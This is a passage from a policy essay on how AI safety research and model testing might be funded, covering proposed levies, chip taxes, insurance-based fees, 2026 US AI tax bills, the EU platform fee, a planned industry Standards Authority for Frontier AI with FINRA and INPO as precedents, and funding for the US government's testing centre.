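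A levy wouldn't solve this, because research groups could take both kinds of money. The levy money would also arrive in the same years as the donors' money and compete for the same few leaders, so part of it might only raise salaries. The case for a levy would then depend less on how much it raised than on whether the body allocating the money was more independent than the donors.

That body would have to decide whether a gift from an AI company's shareholder counts as industry money. British health officials required charities that won gambling prevention grants to promise not to take money directly from the industry. An AI levy that extended this rule to large shareholders could shut out some of the strongest research groups, but if the rule covered only companies, a founder could personally fund groups that the company was barred from funding.

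## Proposals to tax or charge AI developers for safety research

A government that wanted to impose a levy on AI developers would first have to decide how much safety spending the danger justifies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates this in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starting from what Americans already pay to avoid dying. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to the average American (1% × $10 million), more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

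The $100,000 would buy the removal of the whole 1% risk. In Jones's model, money removes only part of it:

risk after spending = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^m]

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, m is total spending in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year of GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, so spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

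With those values, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

The result depends heavily on ξ, the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody has measured. If ξ is a fifth of Jones's figure, optimal spending in his baseline falls to about zero. Jones's slides for a July 2025 talk list the evidence that such spending works as an open question.

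The baseline result also looks too high on Jones's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption, and the 8.1% average has the same problem. If the cost covers all ten years, the same equations give 15.8% only when the starting risk is 10%, and zero when it is below about 2.4%. Large spending could still be right if the estimates in a survey Jones cites are accepted, since the median AI researcher there put the risk at 5% or 10%.

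None of these percentages is a research budget, because the Covid figure was lost output and the model would also count slowing AI down as spending. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, nearly a thousand times what a hypothetical field of 500 outside researchers could use in a year. A legislature choosing between a levy of $300 million and one of $1 billion needs to know what the first few hundred million dollars would achieve. The model is little help with that, because halving the removable risk on its curve takes trillions of dollars.

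### What a chip tax does to the race

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the money on safety research. The tax would raise money, but it would also make compute more expensive for the developers who pay it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the effect of the price alone. In their model, firms race to build an AI system, and each firm splits its compute between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

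performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the firm's research is, and α and β measure how much more it achieves with extra compute. The important term, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets stronger. Safety is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. A stronger system is more likely to win the race, but if there is a disaster, no firm gets the prize and every firm takes a loss.

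If a tax leads two identical firms to halve both kinds of compute, each firm's safety is multiplied by 0.5^(α − θβ). In the table, both firms start at odds of 4 to 1, and α and β are both one half.

| Value of θ | Each firm's odds after the tax | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 to 1 | 72% |
| 1 | 4 to 1, unchanged | 64%, unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 59% |

A higher price therefore makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if it is smaller. Expensive compute helps when stronger systems are much harder to make safe, because it limits how strong they become. If they are only a little harder to make safe, the tax mainly reduces safety work. Real firms would also change how they split their compute, and Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by solving the full game on a computer. The rule held for every combination of values they tested,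 but they did not prove it.

Nobody knows the real value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is more likely than a weak one. They give driverless cars as a counterexample, because few people will buy one unless it is both capable and safe.

This model does not count any benefit from spending the tax revenue. If an allocating body spent it on methods that every firm could use, A would rise. In the bottom row of the table, A would have to rise by about 19% to undo the harm from the tax. So a chip levy could leave everyone worse off if θ is low and the body spends the money badly.

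Exemptions complicate this further, because an exempt firm gets cheaper compute than its rivals. In the model, when θ is high, it is better to make compute cheaper for the stronger firm than for the weaker one, because a weaker firm that catches up puts pressure on the leader to cut corners. A levy that exempted small developers could add to that pressure. When θ is low, making compute cheaper for the weaker firm can be better.

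Rewarding a careful firm with cheaper compute can make the race more dangerous if the firm is only somewhat more careful than its rival, because the rival skimps on safety to keep up. This risk applies to any levy that gives a discount to developers who open their models to outside researchers. A fixed rebate would be safer than a lower rate per chip, because it would not lower the price of each additional chip.

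### Fees based on a survey of experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure against AI catastrophes and require every developer above a certain size to buy the cover, paying a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the run's risk, like the risk-based premiums in deposit insurance, whereas a chip tax charges the same for careless and careful runs of the same size. Trout argues that a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, which leaves developers too little reason to prevent losses beyond their assets, and that private insurers won't cover such losses.

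The United States has done something similar for nuclear power, but it set each plant's fee in proportion to the plant's maximum power output. An operator could therefore lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

In Trout's scheme, a government agency would estimate how much harm a disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate how likely it is. If the agency put the harm at $1 trillion and the experts put the chance that a training run of a certain size would cause it at 0.02%, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $200 million. If new safety methods led the experts to lower their estimate to 0.01%, the fee would fall to $100 million.

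The experts would include the developers, who know the most and have the most to gain from a low estimate. To get honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn more. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to choose "one in a thousand" and 30% do, that answer scores well. An expert who thinks most of the others are honest earns the most by being honest too.

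Trout adds several defences against developers who lie. Most respondents would be independent experts, the government would fine collusion, and the agency could leave out a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. The last rule would let a developer exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees without raising its own. Trout counts on this incentive to break up any agreement to keep estimates low, but it replaces a bias towards low estimates with a bias towards high ones.

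A more serious weakness is that even honest experts can be wrong, and they would have no record of past AI catastrophes to correct them. The scheme may also reward careful companies less than promised. Trout's sample question covers any AI trained on a given amount of compute, so one developer's precautions would lower its fee only if they changed the experts' view of all such models.

### Letting developers choose with matched money

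Trout would use some of the fee revenue to fund safety research through quadratic financing, a formula for matching private contributions with public money:

total for a project = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four firms give $1 million each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 4,000, and the project gets the square of that sum, $16 million. The government supplies $12 million of it. If one firm gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing. The formula treats support from many firms as a sign that the research is a public good, and support from one firm as a sign that the benefit is mostly private.

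This could fund the hypothetical $100 million technique for catching deceptive models, which would save each of five developers $40 million. If each developer gives $4 million, the formula produces exactly $100 million, of which $80 million is public money. If one drops out, the total falls to $64 million and the project fails, so each firm has a reason to stay in. Even if the five firms supplied the $80 million through their fees, each would pay $20 million in all for a benefit of $40 million.

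The formula is easy to cheat, though. A firm that secretly split its $4 million among four shell companies would get $16 million for its favourite project. Trout would police this as fraud, along with deals in which firms fund each other's projects, which would be easy to arrange among only a handful of developers. The match also grows quickly. Ten firms giving $1 million each would draw $90 million from the public fund, so the scheme would need a rule for when the fund runs short.

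The bigger drawback of this compulsory levy is that developers choose the research projects, and public money follows their choices. A study that might embarrass every developer, or convince the experts that training runs are more dangerous than they thought, would probably attract no contributions and therefore no public match. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting because the government sets the agenda through its survey questions, but those questions also give developers an incentive to fund research that lowers the experts' risk estimates, whether or not it lowers the danger.

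One remedy would be to let people outside the industry contribute. If 1,000 people gave $10 each, the formula would turn $10,000 into $10 million. That would give the public real influence over the agenda, but officials would have to check that the donors were real, and a campaign with a good mailing list could win more funding than the best researchers.

### One insurer for every developer

Trout's later article on insurance proposes making the few leading developers each buy at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover and leaving the choice of research to an insurer. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of roughly 6–10% of the amount covered. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. At 6–10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, and the real price could be higher.

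The developers could fill the gap by forming a mutual, as American nuclear operators did. A mutual is an insurer that its customers own and that returns any surplus to them. If the developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover the risk together. Either way, a single insurer would cover every leading developer.

Trout welcomes this, because a single insurer would keep much more of the benefit of safety research. An insurer that covered the losses of all five developers in the $100 million example would save $200 million, so it would fund the research itself. Competing insurers would hesitate, since a rival could win over the newly safer customers with a lower price. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses than competing insurers did.

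The argument fails if courts hold a developer liable only when it falls below normal industry practice, because a monopoly insurer can then keep claims down by keeping normal practice low. Research that raised the standard would expose all its customers to new claims, so the insurer might oppose it. Trout's solution is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Trout also expects that if the mandate let companies insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, the largest would do so, and the shared insurer would lose its biggest customers. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, though the cases he cites come from other industries.

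An insurer would have more power than a grant-making body to get access to developers' models. Outside researchers have to ask for access, but an insurer can refuse cover to a company that won't allow inspections, and under a mandate the company could not operate without cover. A mutual would be less independent, because developers would own it. Trout suggests that they could also lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done. The mutual would have good reason to find out how accidents happen, but much less reason to tell the public. A law could require it to publish its research, though developers would then have to trust that publication would not give away their methods.

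### The tax proposals of 2026

American politicians proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, but mainly to deal with lost jobs and the local costs of data centres. The most detailed is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August. It would tax tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that AI models read and write. A company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise with unemployment.

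The table compares that bill with other proposals. Its details come from Osmonbekov; Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*; Avi-Yonah (2026), *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*; and Hogg (2026), *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*.

| Who proposed it | What it would charge | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues | Tokens or AI revenue | A public jobs programme |
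| Representative Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centres above 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, hazardous waste and infrastructure |
| Senator Ron Wyden | Data centre operators' receipts | Not settled, with priority for people whom AI's economic effects harm |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50% tax, in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Direct payments, health care, education and housing |
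| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | AI companies, or capital gains | A universal basic income |

None of these proposals reserves money for safety research. Casar's bill comes closest. Leddy lists scientific research among the jobs it would support, so the new agency could in theory hire safety researchers. The sponsors' announcement, Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), mentions housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly.

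Even a small share of this money would be a lot for the field. A developer with $20 billion of AI revenue would owe $600 million under the 3% rate, and a tenth of that would be $60 million. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, and 5% of that would be $88 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project gave out in its first round.

Politics probably explains why nobody has proposed this. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to fund help for workers. Safety research would have to compete for the money with laid-off workers and people who live near data centres, who vote and have visible needs. Italy's independent drug trials similarly share a fund with patients who need treatment now.

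Supporters of these taxes also tend to treat safety as a separate subject. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for token taxes partly because AI safety research has concentrated on dangerous capabilities and neglected economic harm. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, are an exception among tax scholars. They want to use tax policy to make AI development safer and call current investment in safety "anemic".

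### Which tax would suit a safety levy

Ramzanali lists 34 tax options for legislatures. Ten are taxes on data centres, ten are on AI companies and their products, and the rest cover chips, data, automation and general tax reform. He recommends no single option, but notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A safety levy on profits would therefore collect nothing from three of the companies whose models most need study.

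Faivre and Cen note a different gap in a token tax, which would apply to the use of finished models but miss much of the work of training them. This may not matter much for a tax meant to address job losses, since AI has to be in use to replace workers. It matters a good deal for safety, though, because a developer could train its most dangerous model, use it only inside the company and owe little or nothing on it.

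A tax on purchases of data centre time would cover training, but Faivre and Cen expect large firms to avoid it by building their own data centres. Electricity use is harder to hide, and taxing it would cover training, internal use and sales. But the data centre's operator would pay this tax, as it would a chip tax, and might serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Defining "AI developer" is also hard, because companies can restructure to stay just below any threshold. Faivre and Cen suggest classifying companies by how they describe themselves to customers. A firm that markets itself as an AI company would pay as one, which might also discourage exaggerated marketing. This would work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, but less well for a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud services.

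Critics argue that any such tax would do more harm than good. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, expects a compute tax to slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. Leddy reports similar worries at the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute about measures that target American data centres. He also reports a warning from two Brookings economists that a tax on AI would achieve far less than its supporters hope. These objections are strongest against a tax big enough to replace lost payroll taxes or pay millions of people, and a safety levy could be much smaller. A 1% charge on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense would raise about $220 million a year at the company's spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, and few companies would move abroad to save 1% of their computing costs. But such a low rate would do little to discourage dangerous training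 runs, so the case for a small levy depends on the research it pays for.

Faivre and Cen point out that a tax also has a procedural advantage in the United States, because it can go into a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Rules that gave researchers access to models or protected their right to publish probably could not go into such a bill, and money can't substitute for them.

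### Europe's fee on large platforms

The European Union already charges large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. Under its Digital Services Act, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay a yearly fee to the European Commission. The Commission estimates what its supervision will cost and divides that cost mainly according to each service's number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

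The cap protects companies from bills they can't afford, but a company with no profit pays nothing, however many users it has. Other companies cover its share, up to their own caps. Meta complained about this when it challenged its fee in court. The same cap on AI developers would exempt OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for as long as they lose money, and leave profitable rivals such as Google to pay for research on all of them.

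Meta and TikTok won their cases in September 2025 on narrower grounds. The EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong legal instrument to set its method of counting users, but it did not strike down the fee itself. Because the method was an essential part of the fee, the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and member governments can block, rather than in the decisions that set each company's fee. The court annulled those decisions but left their effects in place for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

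An AI levy would be easier to challenge in this way, because compute, risk and AI revenue are all harder to measure than user numbers. Britain avoided much of this problem with its gambling levy by setting the rates and base in regulations before it sent the first bills. A fee based on Trout's survey would be more vulnerable to challenge, because it would depend on a method that few judges have seen and on estimates that nobody can check.

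The European fee pays for officials, not outside research. But the Digital Services Act separately requires large platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Researchers apply through a national regulator instead of negotiating with the company. None of the American tax proposals would give researchers similar access.

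## A standards authority set up by AI companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that would pay the AI taxes American politicians have argued over, have been planning their own safety body. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

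The authority would mainly write rules for testing and auditing rather than pay for research, but someone would still have to fund it and decide what it examines. It would be a pooled fund if the companies paid dues voluntarily, but the dues would be a levy if a law required the companies to join.

### How the government dropped out

The idea began as a federally supervised body for AI, which Thomas (2026) proposed in April. Google adopted a version of it in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, head of the AI lab Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers.

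Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review the most advanced models, and the federal government would oversee the body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

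A White House draft of an executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the order, according to 李's Chinese account of The Information's story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

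The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the three companies' discussions to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

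Two weeks later those three companies signed the voluntary White House accord, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised "robust internal controls" and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nobody has settled who is qualified to carry out those audits, so deciding that is an obvious job for the authority. By early December there was no public sign that the authority had launched, and no new details of its design had been published since September.

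### What the companies have and have not settled

李 lists four planned tasks. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors.

The planners had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. A small centre in the US Commerce Department already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted to supplement the government's tests but had not agreed on how to divide the work.

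The companies have not published a budget, a scale of dues or a method of choosing a board. Hassabis wrote in July that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", but he was describing a body under federal supervision. Membership was undecided in September, and Stan notes that the plan did not yet specify any enforcement powers.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. 李 also names three other possible leaders: Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's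 board and advises the Commerce Department's centre. The group had not contacted all of these people.

The advisers are knowledgeable, but some of them would have conflicts of interest. METR already assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, so with Barnes as an adviser the authority would be writing the qualifications for its own adviser's organisation. Good advisers also don't guarantee independence, since the tobacco industry's research council lacked it despite having a board of respected scientists. Who could dismiss the chief executive would matter more, and the companies have not said.

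### FINRA, the model

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses their staff, watches trading for manipulation and resolves disputes. Member fees fund it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Under federal law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join.

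FINRA's main fees are a yearly charge on each firm's revenue, a charge for each registered employee and a fraction of a cent on each share a firm sells. Firms also pay for licensing exams, registrations and reviews of new share offerings. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year. Before a phased increase began in 2022, a firm with $1 billion of revenue owed about $450,000 on that revenue, or 0.045%, and a firm with less than $1 million owed $1,200. Because the fees are compulsory and cover thousands of firms, no single firm can threaten FINRA's budget by leaving.

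FINRA, the securities industry's own regulatory body, answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA drafts rules, inspects firms and can expel them, while the SEC supervises it, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions (Cato Institute, 2026). FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public members than industry members.

Evidence on FINRA's independence is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 disputes between customers and brokers in FINRA arbitration. Both sides receive the same random list of arbitrators and strike out the ones they don't want. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were 40% more likely to end up on a case than those who favoured customers. Firms appear before arbitrators repeatedly and learn their records, while most customers appear only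 once. Developers would have the same advantage if they could pick their auditors from a list approved by the new authority.

FINRA has also missed large frauds. Its own review in 2009 found that it had failed to act on warnings about Allen Stanford, a financier who sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 but had not stopped him either, so industry funding was probably not the main cause. Government supervision is useful only if the supervisor pays attention, and in 2012 GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the SEC had done little to oversee how FINRA governed itself or paid its executives.

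Other critics think FINRA has too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner argument that such bodies are opaque and exercise powers that belong to the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market law group, raises constitutional objections to copying the model for AI. WLF (2026) quotes Thomas's list of the model's key features: compulsory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto what the body does.

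As reported, the planned authority would resemble FINRA at most in being funded by its industry. That probably avoids the constitutional problem, because a private association can set conditions for its members without using government power. But members could also leave, whereas a broker that left FINRA would lose almost all its business. Suppose a developer fails one of the authority's tests, and fixing the model would delay its release by two months and cost $400 million in sales. If leaving would cost the developer $100 million in lost customers, it would be better off leaving.

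### What nuclear operators did

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a closer precedent, because it is a private body. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that one more serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. All American operators are members, and their dues still pay for it.

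INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who know how a plant runs and bring ideas back to their own plants. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers'. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums, so plants with poor grades pay more.

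Peer pressure has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on the job. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, argued that its influence depended on the regulator's backing.

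No American nuclear plant has had a core meltdown since INPO began, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves.

INPO's plant reports are confidential. The NRC can read them, but when a campaign group sued for copies, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more open with inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning its grade.

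Some of INPO's advantages would not carry over to AI. In 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they had little to lose by teaching one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson can reveal a training method. The companies do share the fear that one accident would hurt them all, but AI has no regulator like the NRC to back a standards authority.

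American nuclear operators fund a private institute that gives them confidential criticism, and they also pay for their government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close them down. The NRC has to recover most of its budget in fees, and it charges roughly $5 million a year for each reactor.

| | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority | Commerce Department's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
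| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Nuclear operators | Not public, probably the companies | Taxpayers |
| Can a company stay out? | No, if it sells to the public | In theory, but it would have trouble with insurance | Membership undecided | Yes, testing is voluntary |
| Government's role | The SEC supervises it | The NRC regulates the same plants | None planned | Government runs it |
| What the public sees | Disciplinary records | Almost nothing about individual plants | Not public | No longer publishes its reports |

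### What an industry institute could do well

An authority funded by the companies could have far more money than the government now spends on testing models, and it could pay salaries high enough to keep staff from leaving for the labs. It could also hire from the labs, much as INPO borrows staff from nuclear plant operators.

The authority's greatest advantage may be access to unreleased models. Its founders own these models and could promise, as a condition of membership, to open them to any qualified auditor on the same terms. Assessors now negotiate access separately, and Apollo Research has complained that OpenAI's terms were too narrow. A common rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of letting auditors in, because a company's rivals would have to do the same.

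A private authority could also act quickly, rewriting a test in weeks when a new kind of failure appears. The Washington Examiner argues for a FINRA-style body because frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking.

Someone also has to build the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules gave much more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. A government that later decided to regulate could adopt the authority's standards, as governments often do with private engineering codes. Illinois will need auditors for the yearly audits that its law requires from 2028, so a list of qualified ones would be useful there immediately.

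Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The worry about political control is reasonable, but an authority that three developers founded and paid for would also need protection from those developers.

### Who would hold the authority to its word

Without a supervisor, nobody outside the companies could object if the authority weakened a standard that one of its founding companies was about to fail. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that a handful of executives and officials are already making these decisions without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. On a different question, Lawfare reports that 80% of adults want the government to regulate AI safety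 even if that slows progress.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards (ARI, 2026). A private authority could still set its own rules, but they would have to meet the federal minimum. Companies could compete to exceed that minimum but could not agree to lower it.

In September, Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would then bind developers who had no part in writing them.

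Companies in other industries have used standards bodies to exclude competitors. In 1980 an American association that writes fire safety codes was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from competition law. The companies may have sincerely believed their arguments about the fire risk of plastic, which makes this kind of exclusion hard to police.

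AI companies could tilt the authority's rules in their favor without packing its meetings. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be sensible for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but impossible for one that lets people download them. Testing costs could also favor large companies. If the tests for each model cost a hypothetical $5 million, that would be about 0.02% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year, but 5% of the budget of a rival that spends $100 million. FINRA charges small firms much lower fees, and the new authority could do the same. It could also give seats to smaller developers and to people who use open models before it writes any rules.

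The authority could also take the place of real changes. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by setting up a new organisation. The same three companies had earlier set up the Forum with Microsoft. A fair early test would be whether the authority has published a standard that one of its founders fails, and whether that founder then delayed a model.

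### Paying for the government's centre instead

The obvious public alternative to an authority set up by AI companies is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests models for the government and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

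Developer fees could close that gap cheaply. At the 0.05% rate proposed for the AI Assessment Fund, a fee on Anthropic's compute spending alone would more than double CAISSI's budget. CAISSI would need about $70 million more to match the British institute. Raising that much at the same rate would require fees on $140 billion of compute spending, so all the largest developers would have to pay.

CAISSI has problems besides funding. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will let politics alter the findings, while others hope it will bring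 the centre more influence and funding. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the government's testing framework in August but had not released it.

Higher fees would not protect CAISSI from staff cuts or make it publish its reports. The Office of Financial Research had plenty of money from the banks, and the Treasury still cut most of its staff. A larger CAISSI that kept its reports secret would tell the public as little as INPO does, without the frankness that INPO's secrecy may encourage among nuclear plant operators.

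CAISSI also develops tests with private partners. In October Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, one of the developers whose models CAISSI might test, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. Fee income could pay for staff to build such tests inside the government.

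Legislation could protect CAISSI better than its current arrangements do. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. A stronger law would add the fees, give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results by a deadline, with narrow exceptions for information that would help an attacker.

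The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates the benefits and risks of such fees. Drug companies pay more than $4 million to submit most new medicines, and in return the FDA agrees to deadlines for its reviews. The money let it hire many more reviewers and decide faster. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, a result that FDA staff disputed. The companies also negotiate the programme's terms with the agency every five years. An AI law could charge developers for testing without promising them a quick decision.

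The FDA can collect these fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, which stops legislators from replacing public money with industry money. The same rule might backfire for CAISI, because a Congress that wanted to end the testing could cut off all the fees by cutting a $10 million appropriation. A safer rule would let the centre collect fees regardless of how much Congress contributed, though companies would then pay for most of the centre.
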